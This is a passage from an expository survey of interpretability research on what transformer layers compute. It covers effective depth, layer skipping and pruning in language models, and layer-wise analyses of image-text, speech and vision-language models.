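Csordás and colleagues studied whether deeper models use their extra layers for new steps or to split the same work into smaller steps. They worked mainly with Llama 3.1 70B and also tested other Llama models and Qwen 3.

They first measured the length of what each layer adds relative to the length of the residual stream. This ratio dropped sharply around the middle of the network, especially for attention, and rose again only in the last few layers. The direction of the additions changed at about the same depth. Layers before the midpoint mostly added vectors that partly cancelled what was already in the residual stream, while later layers mostly reinforced it.

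A small addition can still be important, so they also skipped one layer $s$ at a time and measured how much this changed what each higher layer $l$ added:

$$\frac{\big\lVert(h_l-h_{l-1})-(\bar h_l-\bar h_{l-1})\big\rVert}{\lVert h_l-h_{l-1}\rVert}$$

Here $\bar h$ is the representation in the run without layer $s$. The result is 0 if layer $l$ adds the same vector as before, and 1 if the change in that vector is as large as the original vector.

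Csordás and colleagues found that skipping a layer in the second half of a model affected the layers above it much less than skipping one in the first half, but affected the model's output about as much. They also skipped a layer only for tokens up to a certain position and measured the effect on later tokens. Skipping a second-half layer had almost no effect, except for a few layers near the top. Second-half layers therefore seem to refine the current prediction largely independently of one another, without computing results that later tokens can reuse.

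*From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) applied the skipping test to protein models and found that skipping later layers had weak effects there too. In the protein models that don't generate their output from left to right, skipping a region of early layers also had weak effects.

If a model solves a problem in steps, harder problems should require more layers. To check this, Csordás and colleagues summarised the influence of all layers in a depth score:

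$$d=\frac{\sum_l l\,e_l}{\sum_l e_l}$$

where $e_l$ is the effect of skipping layer $l$ on later tokens. The score did not rise with the difficulty of competition maths problems or with the number of facts that a question required the model to combine. Like the centre of gravity, however, this score is an average. It would stay the same if a harder problem used more layers at both ends of the range.

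On simple arithmetic problems, they also replaced individual tokens' vectors with an uninformative average at different layers. All the numbers mattered until about the middle of the network, including those needed only for later steps. If the model had worked through the problem step by step across its layers, the numbers for later steps should have mattered up to higher layers.

Unless stated otherwise, Csordás and colleagues' results come from ten random GSM8K problems. Their depth scores used 20 examples per difficulty level. They recorded the largest effect across tokens and prompts because some later layers might be important only occasionally. A sample of ten problems could easily include no such cases, which weakens the claim that later layers hardly build on each other.

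In *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025) extended the analysis to Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They estimated each model's effective depth, the layer after which it mostly refines its prediction. The ratio of effective depth to total depth stayed roughly constant across model sizes. Effective depth was no greater in models trained to write out long chains of reasoning, and it did not rise consistently with task difficulty.

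Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates are unstable. The estimates depend heavily on how they define that layer. For the 32-billion-parameter base model, the share was 0.69 to 0.73 when they used the point where additions start to reinforce the residual stream, and 0.91 to 0.97 when they used two measures based on the logit lens. The estimates also varied between tests. By one logit-lens measure, the effective depth of a 1.5-billion-parameter model was 0.07 on GSM8K but 0.75 and 0.89 on two other tests.

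### Answers that require several facts

The swap of "Texas" for "California" inside Claude 3.5 Haiku is good evidence that a model can recall an intermediate fact and then use it. *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024) tests recall and use separately, since a model might recall the fact but reach the answer another way.

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied the order of the two steps with prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the model has to identify John Lennon and then Yoko Ono. To exclude shortcuts, they removed prompts that the model could still answer when "Imagine" or "the performer of" was missing.

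They used Patchscopes, a method that inserts a vector from one prompt into another prompt that asks the model to describe an entity. They looked for the intermediate entity at the word "Imagine" and for the answer at the end of the prompt. The table gives the average layer at which each first appeared when the model answered correctly.

| Model | Total layers | Intermediate entity | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
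| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 16.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 16.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 13.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 30.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 14.1 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 13.5 |

In every model, the intermediate entity appeared before the answer, as step-by-step processing would require. This is consistent with the main results of Csordás and colleagues, because the answer usually appeared by about the model's midpoint, and they also found that layers in the first half build on each other. But Patchscopes may detect the answer too early, because the inserted vector passes through more layers in the second prompt, and these could complete a step that the original run had not finished.

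Biran and colleagues also studied questions that the models answered incorrectly despite encoding both facts. They suspected that the models had identified the intermediate entity too late, when the remaining layers no longer contained the knowledge needed for the second step. To test this, they copied a vector from a higher layer back to a lower one and reran the layers in between. This could correct up to 66 percent of the wrong answers.

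That figure counts a question as a success if any choice of layers worked, and a 32-layer model has 496 ways to copy a vector from a higher layer to a lower one. The result still supports the idea that some failures happen because the model runs out of suitable layers. The timing evidence is less consistent, because the intermediate entity appeared in later layers for wrong answers than for correct ones in only four of the six models.

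Longer chains of facts don't follow such a clear order. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used Patchscopes on questions that required up to four facts. In Llama 3 8B, the final answer to four-fact questions first appeared at layer 4.2 on average, while the first intermediate entity appeared at layer 5.6. Two-fact questions did not show this reversal.

Liu and colleagues suggest that models recall many related facts in parallel in the early layers and select an answer later. Their test set included only questions for which the model knew every fact, but it did not exclude questions the model could answer from part of the wording, so some early answers may be good guesses. The concern about extra computation in Patchscopes also applies here. If models do recall facts in parallel, longer chains need not use more layers, and Csordás and colleagues found that they did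 not on the same collection of questions.

Curth and colleagues tried to measure depth more precisely with short stories about family relationships. In one example, Michael has a son named John, John has a sister named Elizabeth, and the model must complete "Elizabeth is Michael's" with "daughter". Each problem took 2 to 10 steps to solve, but the answer was always one token. Hu and colleagues had averaged their measures over many answer tokens, which could hide differences between easy and hard problems.

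In some of the larger models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the correct answer appeared several layers earlier for easier stories. Most smaller models did not show this difference. Curth and colleagues also replaced vectors in the middle of a run to see when information moved between words. In longer stories, each relationship began to affect later words at a lower layer.

The evidence was clearer after fine-tuning on the task. When the stories were longer, GPT-2 and Pythia models started combining information earlier and finished later, a change that a depth score based on an average layer could miss. When the researchers fine-tuned all the weights, answers to harder stories also emerged at higher layers, but the models lost their general language ability and did worse on stories longer than those in training. When the researchers limited fine-tuning to small changes in the attention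 steps, the models kept these abilities, but their answers emerged at about the same layer regardless of difficulty.

Csordás and colleagues also found that small models trained from scratch on mathematics used more layers for later steps, unlike most of their examples from a fine-tuned Llama model. Transformers can therefore learn to vary how many layers they use, but ordinary language training may do little to encourage this. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), even models with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training did poorly on a simple two-step question about three people's birth years. The best scored about 50 percent, compared with 33.3 percent for guessing, and most of this advantage disappeared when the prompt included 500 tokens of unrelated text. This result may not hold for models with much more training.

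### What suffers when layers are removed for good

If many later layers contribute little, deleting them permanently should make a model cheaper to run without making it much worse. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, tested this kind of pruning. To choose a block of $n$ layers, they measured the angle between the last token's vectors before and after each possible block:

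$$d=\frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\frac{h_l\cdot h_{l+n}}{\lVert h_l\rVert\,\lVert h_{l+n}\rVert}$$

"The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers" removed the block of layers with the smallest angle between its input and output representations, so that the layer above would receive an input close to the one it was trained on. A small amount of further training, which the paper calls healing, helped the model adjust to the remaining mismatch.

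On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, accuracy hardly changed until the researchers removed a certain share of the layers, then fell abruptly to chance. The threshold was 45 to 55 percent in Llama 2 models, 35 percent in Mistral 7B, 25 percent in Phi-2 and about 20 percent in Qwen models. With healing, removing the deepest layers except the last worked almost as well as choosing a block by its angle.

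The models' predictions of ordinary text became steadily worse as more layers were removed. Llama 2 70B's scores on GSM8K and on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, also fell with any amount of pruning. Gromov and colleagues suggest that the lower layers hold most of the knowledge and that the deeper ones matter more for reasoning.

Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, showed that the effect of deleting layers also depends on how the test is scored. They deleted layers from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and tested the models on MMLU. Nearly all the damage came from deleting the earliest layers when they compared only the probabilities of the possible answers, but deleting middle and deep layers also caused large losses when the models had to generate an answer.

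Each token a model generates is another chance to make a mistake. If a damaged model had a 1 percent chance of a fatal mistake at each token, it would complete a 200-token solution without one only about 13 percent of the time. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Gromov and colleagues' pruned model stayed robust on MMLU even when it wrote out its reasoning first. They had healed the model after pruning, which may have removed errors caused by unfamiliar inputs.

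The evidence that deep layers are specifically responsible for reasoning is also mixed. In Qwen3-8B, Song and colleagues found that deleting some layers, such as 6, 23 and 35, caused especially large drops on GSM8K, in the worst cases more than 50 percentage points. Layer 6 is near the bottom, and layer 35 is the last (counting from 0), whose removal often hurts performance whatever the task. On HellaSwag, deleting middle or late layers from Llama-3.1-8B made almost no difference, in contrast to Gromov and colleagues' result. The results may differ because the two studies used different models and scoring methods, or because Song and colleagues deleted a single layer instead of a block.

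### The dispute in 2026

Recent work has moved from how much damage a deletion does to how much layers depend on each other. Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, isolated the part of a layer's addition that depends on the layer before it:

$$U=g_2\big(h+g_1(h)\big)-g_2(h)$$

This is zero if the second layer adds the same vector whether or not the first layer has run. For groups of up to six neighbouring layers, they also subtracted everything smaller groups could explain. They then divided the length of $U$ by the length of the last layer's full addition. This ratio can exceed 1, so it isn't a percentage. In Pythia-6.9B, it rose during training from 0.30 to 0.54 for pairs and from 0.02 to 1.40 for groups of six. It increased for all five group sizes in all seven models tested.

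For a pair of layers, removing $U$ from a run leaves $h+g_1(h)+g_2(h)$, as if both layers had worked in parallel on the same input. This always hurt predictions more than removing a random vector of the same length. In Pythia-6.9B, removing $U$ multiplied perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, by 6.6, while removing the random vector multiplied it by 3.0. The model therefore depends on some of its layers working in sequence.

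This doesn't show that the layers carry out separate steps of reasoning. Kim and Lim calculate $U$ from runs with missing layers, which they acknowledge create artificial states. As a layer becomes specialised during training, it may react more strongly to unfamiliar input, which would also increase $U$. The study covers only neighbouring layers, so it can't measure how the two halves of a model depend on each other.

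Kim and Lim also found that pairs of layers with similar representations generally had weaker interactions, but that similarity was not a reliable guide to which layers to prune. In Amber-7B, deleting the two-layer block with the highest CKA similarity raised perplexity from 11.0 to 55.7, while deleting the block with the lowest similarity raised it to only 26.9.

Other studies support the view that extra layers mostly repeat or subdivide work. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) concludes that most layers act like members of an ensemble, whose combined estimate is better than any single member's, rather than like successive steps in building a complex idea. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) reports that transformers of different depths, trained on the same artificial data, spread the same computation across their layers. The task needed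 only a fixed number of steps, so the extra layers had nothing new to compute. The match between shallow and deep models at the same relative depth may likewise reflect what the training task requires rather than a limit on what deep models can do.

The design of the residual stream also matters. In *DepthBench*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models with about 400 million parameters and different numbers of layers, making the deeper models narrower to keep the total size constant. The table shows the average prediction error on new text for three designs.

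| Design | 16 layers | 32 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Standard residual stream | 2.759 | 2.782 |
| Several parallel streams (hyper-connections) | 2.729 | 2.699 |
| Direct access to all earlier layers (full attention residuals) | 2.751 | 2.718 |

A deeper and narrower model performed slightly worse with a standard residual stream but better with either of the other designs, and the improvement continued up to 70 layers. The inefficiency that Csordás and colleagues found is therefore probably not inherent to depth. However, simplified versions of both designs benefited less consistently, and models with hyper-connections showed no clear benefit from depth at 1.6 billion parameters.

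Researchers still disagree mainly about how often models use their layers for successive steps of reasoning, and whether they use more layers for harder problems. Biran and colleagues found evidence that models answer some questions combining two facts in successive steps, while Curth and colleagues found that models adapt to difficulty only to a limited extent before fine-tuning. DepthBench doesn't settle either question, because a deeper model can predict text better by making finer adjustments, without longer chains of reasoning.

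## BERT-style image-text models and speech models

In a text model, layer 0 already identifies every word. A model that takes images or speech starts from pixels or sound waves, so its layers must also identify the objects or words. Researchers have used probes and similarity measures to study how this changes the order in which information appears across the layers.

### One stack or two

The image-text encoders of 2019 and 2020 took an image and a caption as input. An object detector picked out regions of the image, such as a face or a hat, and produced a vector for each, typically 36 per image. The encoder then processed these vectors together with the caption's tokens.

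UNITER puts text-token and image-region vectors through a single stack of layers. Its base version has the same structure as BERT-base, and its training starts from BERT's weights. At every layer, any token and any region can attend to each other. *Vision-Language Pre-training* (2022), a survey, lists three of its training tasks: predicting masked words, predicting masked regions, and judging whether an image and a text belong together.

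*LXMERT* (2019) describes a model with two stacks, nine layers for text and five for images. Five further layers join them through cross-attention, in which the queries come from one input and the keys and values from the other. To update the word "hat", the model computes

$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q_{\text{text}}K_{\text{image}}^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V_{\text{image}}$$

so this step adds only information from the image. Regions draw on the text in the same way, and each input then attends to itself again.

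### How far image and text mix

Cao, Gan and colleagues (2020) compared the two designs layer by layer in *Behind the Scene*. For each image and caption, they grouped all the vectors at a layer into two clusters, without using information about which vectors came from the image. They then calculated the normalised mutual information between the clusters and the true division into image and text. A score of 1 means that the clusters match this division perfectly, and a score near 0 means that they are nearly unrelated to it. The table covers the layers where the two inputs can interact, which are all 12 in UNITER and the last five in LXMERT.

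| Model | Captions | Lowest of these layers | Highest score | Top layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNITER | Whole image (Flickr30k) | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| UNITER | Single regions (Visual Genome) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| LXMERT | Whole image (Flickr30k) | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| LXMERT | Single regions (Visual Genome) | 0.43 | 0.78 | 0.57 |

Image and text representations mix more with depth in UNITER, while in LXMERT they move apart until the last layer. Cao and colleagues suggest that LXMERT keeps them distinct because it uses separate weights for images and text.

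The trend in UNITER is less gradual than the summary implies. An untrained UNITER scored 0.99 at every layer, so most of the effect of training is already present at layer 1. On Flickr30k, the trained model's score then stayed between 0.36 and 0.41 up to layer 8 and dropped to 0.20 by layer 10. Even where the score is low, a trained probe might still tell image vectors from text vectors without error, because clustering finds only the largest division among the vectors.

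Cao and colleagues found that, for most kinds of object, the UNITER attention head that most strongly links an image region to the phrase describing it is at about the same depth, in layer 9. For animals, this head gave the matching phrase an attention weight of 0.285, compared with 0.139 for a random phrase. The researchers also trained probes to name the relation between two regions, such as "wearing" or "holds", and accuracy rose from 45.3 percent at layer 8 to 54.4 percent at layer 9.

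The relation probe may rely on the caption rather than the image. Its accuracy was 36.4 percent on the object detector's own vectors, and no better than about 37 percent on UNITER's vectors when Cao and colleagues paired the image with an unrelated caption. In LXMERT, accuracy was about 36 percent throughout the image-only layers and jumped to 67.8 percent at the first joint layer. With an unrelated caption, accuracy at that layer fell to 13.2 percent, far below that of the detector's vectors. The joint layers therefore seem to add so much text information to the region vectors that an unrelated caption obscures the relation. Some information about relations remains, because a probe for whether two regions are related at all still reached 87 percent.

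Cao and colleagues tested whether text or image dominates in UNITER by measuring how much attention the special token at the start of the input gives to each. Many applications use only this token's top-layer vector. The token attended more to text than to image regions, especially in the middle layers. Training had reversed the balance, since in an untrained UNITER the image received 0.66 of the attention and the text 0.28, partly because there are usually more regions than words. But attention weights are weak evidence of influence, as attention sinks show. An experiment by Frank, Bugliarello and Elliott, cited in *Finding Structural Knowledge in Multimodal-BERT* (Milewski, de Lhoneux and Moens, 2022), found that such models use the image to predict text much more than they use text to predict the image, so the image can matter to the text even if it receives less attention.

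### What image training does to grammar

Cao and colleagues also gave the models sentences without images and repeated most of the sentence-level tests that Jawahar and colleagues had run on BERT. The table gives the best accuracy in percent for five of the nine tasks, with the layer that achieved it in brackets. The LXMERT results cover only its nine text layers.

| Task | BERT-base | UNITER | LXMERT |
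|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | 96.2 (3) | 88.8 (2) | 83.8 (7) |
| Sequence of top-level phrases | 84.1 (7) | 79.0 (7) | 67.2 (8) |
| Two neighbouring words swapped | 87.0 (9) | 81.6 (10) | 64.9 (8) |
| Tense | 90.0 (9) | 86.6 (11) | 75.6 (6) |
| Two joined clauses swapped | 78.7 (9) | 62.1 (11) | 58.7 (8) |

UNITER roughly keeps BERT's order, with sentence length peaking in the lower layers and the other tasks in higher ones, but it scores lower than BERT throughout. LXMERT scores lower still, perhaps because its text layers did not start from BERT's weights.

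Milewski and colleagues applied the structural probe for parse trees to BERT-base, UNITER and the two-stack model ViLBERT. On newspaper sentences, probe scores changed similarly across the layers of all three models. Both image-text models scored highest at layer 7, where Hewitt and Manning had also found BERT-base's best trees, but they scored clearly lower than BERT-base. On image captions, the three models scored nearly the same.

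The gap on newspaper text more likely comes from long training on short, simple captions, which probably made the models lose some of what they had inherited from BERT about more complex sentences. The missing image is probably not the cause, because scores hardly changed when Milewski and colleagues hid the image that belonged to a caption. The loss affects how well the grammar can be read from the models, but has much less effect on which layers it can be read from.

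The probe worked less well on images. Milewski and colleagues arranged each image's regions in a tree that followed the grammar of its caption, then tried to recover the distances between regions in this tree from the region vectors. The scores fell with layer depth and were lower than those for the object detector's vectors.

Most later systems pass image tokens to a large language model instead, so these results describe an older design.

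### Sounds and words in speech models

Self-supervised speech models learn from recordings without transcripts. In wav2vec 2.0, convolutional layers turn the sound wave into one vector, or frame, every 20 milliseconds. These frames are layer 0 of a transformer with 12 or 24 layers. Training hides stretches of frames, and the model has to pick out the true content of each hidden frame from among distractors.

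Pasad, Chou and Livescu (2021), in *Layer-wise Analysis of a Self-supervised Speech Representation Model*, compared each layer with several descriptions of the same speech. They used projection-weighted CCA to compare the layers with the energy in different frequency bands, for sound, and with GloVe word vectors, for meaning. For phones (individual speech sounds) and words, they clustered the layers' vectors and calculated mutual information, much as Voita and colleagues had done for text. The last convolutional layers and the first transformer layers were closest to the frequency bands. The other properties peaked in higher layers.

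| Property | 12-layer model | 24-layer model |
|---|---|---|
| Phone identity | 6–7 | 11 and 18–19 |
| Word identity | About the same as phones | 12–18 |
| Word meaning | 7–8 | 14–16 |

Pasad and colleagues describe this as a hierarchy from acoustics through phones and words to meaning, but in the smaller model, phones, words and meaning nearly coincide. In the larger one, phone information dips in the same middle layers where word information is high. Another 24-layer model, trained on 960 hours of speech instead of 60,000, had no such dip, so it seems to depend on the amount of data, not the number of layers.

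The comparison with GloVe is also a loose test of whether a layer encodes meaning. A word has the same GloVe vector in every context, so if words are easy to identify from a layer, its representations will match GloVe to some extent.

The same problem affects a later comparison with BERT. *What Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Know About Words?* (Pasad, Chien and colleagues, 2023) found that pronunciation peaked in lower layers than syntax and meaning in all ten speech models studied. In the smaller models, syntax and meaning peaked in the same layers. The paper contrasts this with Tenney and colleagues' results for BERT and suggests that speech models use most of their layers to process sounds. But its measures of syntax and meaning were again fixed for each word, so "light" was 52 percent noun and 41 percent adjective in every sentence. Two properties that follow from word identity could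 easily peak together, even if the model processes syntax and meaning in context at different depths.

A probe might identify words in a speech model that represents only their sounds, since /k/, /æ/ and /t/ are enough to identify "cat". *Do speech foundation models really learn words?* (Huo and Dunbar, 2026) tested this by estimating the average vector for each phoneme and subtracting it from the frames. A linear probe on a single frame could still identify the word more than 90 percent of the time at the best layers, which were 7 and 8 in wav2vec 2.0 and 9 and 10 in HuBERT, a similar model with a different training target. Subtracting the averages for sequences of three phonemes reduced accuracy more, especially for words of three to six phonemes, but accuracy at these layers stayed well above what the three phonemes alone would allow.

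The middle and upper layers therefore spread information about the whole word to each of its frames. This strengthens the earlier claim that speech models encode words, but Huo and Dunbar stress that it doesn't show whether the models encode word meanings.

### Why the top layers turn back towards the input

In wav2vec 2.0, Pasad and colleagues found that similarity to layer 0 falls through the lower and middle layers, then rises again in the upper layers, where phone and word information declines. They compare this pattern with the token reconstruction that Voita and colleagues found near the top of a masked text model.

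Both cases probably have the same cause, which is that the model must end by identifying something that was in the input. A text model has to recover the word, whereas wav2vec 2.0 has to recover the local sound, which makes phones and words harder for a probe to decode.

If the training target makes the top layers resemble the input again, a different target should change those layers. HuBERT offers a test because it is trained in two stages. A first model learns to predict which cluster a hidden frame's acoustic features belong to. A second model, trained from scratch, predicts clusters of the first model's layer 6 vectors, which already contain information about phones. *Comparative layer-wise analysis of self-supervised speech models* (Pasad, Shi and Livescu, 2022) studied 11 models and found that the return to the input was much weaker in HuBERT and others with this kind of target. Phone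 and word information also stayed high in layers closer to the top. In untrained models, the representations hardly changed from layer to layer, so the architecture alone can't produce the pattern.

HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 also differ in the form of their training objective, so either the objective or the target could explain why their layers differ. In *Understanding When and Where Self-Supervised Speech Models Learn Phonemes and Prosodic Cues*, Tanibata, Takahashi and colleagues (2026) tested this by comparing HuBERT's two training stages, which use the same objective but different targets, after the same number of updates. Phonemes were easiest to read at layer 5 in the first stage and layer 9 in the second, which is strong evidence that the target determines this depth. In wav2vec 2.0, the probe's F1 score for phonemes was 0.83 at layer 8 but only 0.72 and 0.69 at the top two layers, in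 line with the 2021 result.

*Tracking the emergence of linguistic structure in self-supervised models learning from speech* (de Heer Kloots, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to nine kinds of structure in six models trained on Dutch. In wav2vec 2.0 and first-stage HuBERT, acoustic, phonetic and syllable structure peaked one after another, and most word-level and syntactic information peaked together at layer 7. In second-stage HuBERT, by contrast, syntax and meaning peaked at lower layers than phones, syllables and word forms, which remained easy to decode up to the top layer.

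This result conflicts with a 2023 finding, which included second-stage HuBERT, that pronunciation always peaks in lower layers than syntax and meaning. The languages and measures differed, so the models themselves may not be the cause. Still, it is unsafe to assume a fixed order from sound to meaning, since a training target that rewards phonetic detail can bring that detail to the top layers.

In the 2021 results, at least one of wav2vec 2.0's last two layers departed from the trend, but only when no frames were masked, and this remains unexplained. The anomaly disappeared when Pasad and colleagues masked frames, as in training, and analyzed only the masked ones. Perhaps training constrains the top layers' vectors for unmasked frames only loosely, because the model has to identify just the masked ones.

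In the top layers of pre-trained wav2vec 2.0, representations become more similar to the input again. Fine-tuning the model to transcribe speech changed the upper layers most and removed this reversal. Pasad and colleagues therefore tried replacing the top three layers' weights with random ones before fine-tuning on ten minutes of transcribed speech. This lowered the word error rate on clean recordings from 49.0 to 44.1 percent. With ten hours of speech, replacing only the top layer's weights lowered it from 11.3 to 10.9 percent.

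Their 2022 comparison also tested whether learned mixing weights, like those Tenney and colleagues used, identify the most useful layers. Across ten combinations of model and task, the weights had an average rank correlation of 0.66 with how well each layer performed on its own. The correlation was 0.90 for each layer's similarity to word labels, which was measured without training on the task.

### Vision and language models trained apart

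Vision and language models can develop similar representations even if neither has ever received the other's kind of input. He, Trott and Khosla (2025), in *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels*, studied where in the two networks this similarity appears. They gave 1,000 photographs to vision transformers trained only on images, and captions of the same photographs to language models such as BLOOM and OpenLLaMA. For every pair of layers, they fitted a linear map from one model's vectors $X$ to the other's $Y$:

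$$\hat W=\arg\min_W\lVert XW-Y\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert W\rVert^2$$

The second term discourages large weights, which limits overfitting. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual values on images left out of the fit, averaged over the entries of $Y$.

The earliest layers of the two models predicted each other poorly, while their middle and late layers predicted each other best. Even early language layers could predict late vision layers fairly well, but early vision layers predicted no language layer well. He et al. conclude that language models move away from surface form sooner than vision models do.

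The difference in inputs may be part of the explanation. The caption "a dog on a beach" explicitly mentions the dog and the beach, while a vision model needs many layers to identify a dog from pixels. Early language layers therefore already contain much of the information that vision models compute in their late layers.

Predicting a caption's vector from a photograph requires information about the caption's wording, which the photograph doesn't determine, while predicting an image's vector from a caption requires visual details that the caption leaves out. Averaging the vectors of several captions for one photograph mainly improved prediction from vision to language, and averaging those of several images for one caption mainly improved the reverse. Averaging removes details that vary between examples, so we would expect these gains if such details limit the scores.

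He and colleagues then edited the inputs to test whether the similarity depends on meaning, this time using vectors from the second-to-last layers. Rotating the photographs slightly or removing their colour made little difference in the main set of models. Removing the background lowered the scores, and removing the objects lowered them more. These results support the idea that the similarity is based on content, but they don't show how its basis changes with depth.

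The results for scrambled captions are harder to interpret. Scrambling made caption vectors much harder to predict from image vectors, possibly because a random word order changes the caption's vector in ways that can't be predicted from the image. In the main set of models, scrambling did not make image vectors harder to predict from captions, so the words were enough in any order. In three further families of language models, scrambling lowered the scores in both directions, so word order seems to contribute something there.

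CKA gave broadly similar results for the edits, but it can't test the asymmetry because it is symmetric. The rise with depth may also depend on the measure, as it did when Wu and Khosla compared language models with each other. Because He and colleagues changed only the inputs, their results don't show that either kind of model uses the shared part of its representation.

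## Image tokens inside a language model

Most recent systems that answer questions about images add an image encoder to an existing language model. LLaVA 1.5, an open model that appears in many studies, divides an image into 576 square patches. Its encoder is CLIP, a vision transformer that learned to match images with captions, and it produces a vector $v_i$ for each patch. A small network called the projector then maps this vector into the language model's input space:

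$$p_i=W_2\,\sigma(W_1v_i)$$

Here $W_1$ and $W_2$ are learned matrices and $\sigma$ is a non-linear function. The result, $p_i$, is an image token. The language model receives the image tokens followed by the embeddings of the question's tokens, and runs the same layers on all of them:

$$[p_1,\dots,p_{576},\,e_1,\dots,e_T]$$

LLaVA is a left-to-right model and the image comes before the question, so the question's tokens can attend to the image tokens but not the reverse. The question therefore doesn't affect an image token's vector at any layer.

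A text token's vector at layer 0 has to be a row of the embedding table, but the projector can output any vector at all. In *LatentLens*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) trained projectors with a loss that covers only the caption:

$$-\sum_t\log p(y_t\mid y_{<t},\text{image})$$

where $y_t$ is the caption's $t$-th token. Nothing in this loss compares an image token with a word. Any vector that leads the later layers to the right caption will do, and many patches show something that no single token names, such as the edge of a striped sleeve.

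The projector usually takes its input from the encoder's second-to-last layer. In *Seeing Before Answering*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried the other layers in two video models built like LLaVA, without retraining them. Across seven tests, another layer beat the default in 13 of 14 cases, by 0.4 to 3.3 percentage points. The researchers chose the best layer using the same questions they used to measure the gain, so some of these wins may be luck. They also calculated each layer's matrix-based entropy over 100 examples from each test. In one model, the three layers with the highest entropy always included the best one, while in the other they only indicated roughly where it was.

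### Whether image tokens turn into words

*Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (Neo, Ong and colleagues, 2024) applied the logit lens to image tokens in LLaVA 1.5. In the upper layers, the top token often described the patch. For part of a patterned sweater it was "diam", presumably the start of "diamond". In 170 photographs with a large object, an average of 23.7 percent of the object's patches gave the object's name at the best layer for each photograph. The best layer was, on average, 25.7 out of 33. In a smaller model, Qwen2-VL-2B, the share of patches was 6.5 percent.

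Neo and colleagues conclude that image tokens become closer to words in later layers. But Krojer and colleagues argue that the logit lens misses the meaning of many image tokens. They ran about 3 million short image descriptions through each language model and stored token vectors from eight of its layers. For each image token, they looked up the five stored vectors, from any layer, with the highest cosine similarity to it. A patch of a building, for example, matched the word "stories" in a description of a building "with many stories".

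GPT-5 judged whether at least one of the five words fitted the image. Averaged over all the layers studied in 15 models, 68 percent of image tokens passed, compared with 24 percent using words from the logit lens and 32 percent using the nearest rows of the embedding table. The criterion was generous, since a word could also pass if it was loosely related to the patch or named something elsewhere in the image. The same criterion was used for all three methods. In the nine models that Krojer and colleagues trained, most image tokens passed even at layer 0.

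The logit lens does badly here because it shows what might come next, which need not be what the patch contains. For example, on a patch containing the printed word "couch", the new method returned "couch" and the logit lens returned "potato". A rise in the logit lens's score with depth is therefore poor evidence that image tokens gain meaning in later layers.

Image tokens at layer 0 were most similar to text vectors from the middle of the language model, often layer 8 or 16, and they changed little from layer to layer. This is plausible because an image token has passed through a whole encoder, so it is more like the vector of a word in context than the vector of a word on its own.

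If early image tokens resemble text from higher layers, that could also explain an apparently conflicting result in *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs* (2025). The paper used sparse autoencoders trained for a language-only Gemma 2 2B and found that image tokens matched the model's language features only from about layer 18 of 26. An autoencoder trained on a low layer would describe these early tokens badly even though they are meaningful.

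Krojer and colleagues did not test whether the models use what their method finds. Neo and colleagues tested whether LLaVA uses the image tokens at an object's location by replacing them at the input with an average image token. Replacing the object's tokens and their neighbours, about 33 in all, removed the object from 72 percent of the descriptions that had mentioned it and made 87 percent of the correct answers to questions about it wrong. Replacing 40 random tokens had these effects on 2 percent of the descriptions and none of the answers. Information about an object is therefore still mostly at the object's own position when it enters the language model.

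### From the image to the answer

The model produces its answer at the last position of the input, so information from the image has to get there through attention. Researchers can block a route by adding $-\infty$ to the attention scores between two groups of tokens before the softmax, which sets those attention weights to zero. In *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024), Zhang, Yadav and colleagues did this in the 40-layer LLaVA-1.5-13B, blocking routes in nine neighbouring layers at a time. They used six types of question, such as "Is the door to the right or to the left of the bed?", and kept only questions the model answered correctly. The last column gives the fall in the correct answer's probability, relative to its original value.

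| Blocked route | Layers with the largest effect | Fall in probability |
|---|---|---|
| Image to question | 0–4 | About 60% on average |
| Image to question | Around 10 | About 21% for four question types, less for the other two |
| Question to last position | Middle layers | Up to about 30% |
| Image to last position | None | Negligible for most question types |

Zhang and colleagues then blocked the patches containing the objects in the question separately from the rest of the image. Blocking the rest of the image caused most of the early effect, and blocking the objects caused most of the effect around layer 10. They conclude that the question's tokens first receive a general impression of the image and later the details they need. The evidence for the second step is stronger, because cutting off hundreds of tokens in the lowest layers gives the question's tokens very unfamiliar inputs,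 and part of the 60 percent may therefore be general damage.

With the logit lens at the last position, the answer appeared in lower case ("right") around the middle of the network. In higher layers, the capitalised form that the model outputs ("Right") replaced it.

Neo and colleagues reached a different conclusion about how information about an object reaches the last position. They blocked attention from the last position to the object's tokens and their neighbours. LLaVA 1.5 kept 82 percent of its performance when they did this in layers 15 to 24, and 67 percent when they did it in all layers. They infer that the last position takes this information directly from the image tokens.

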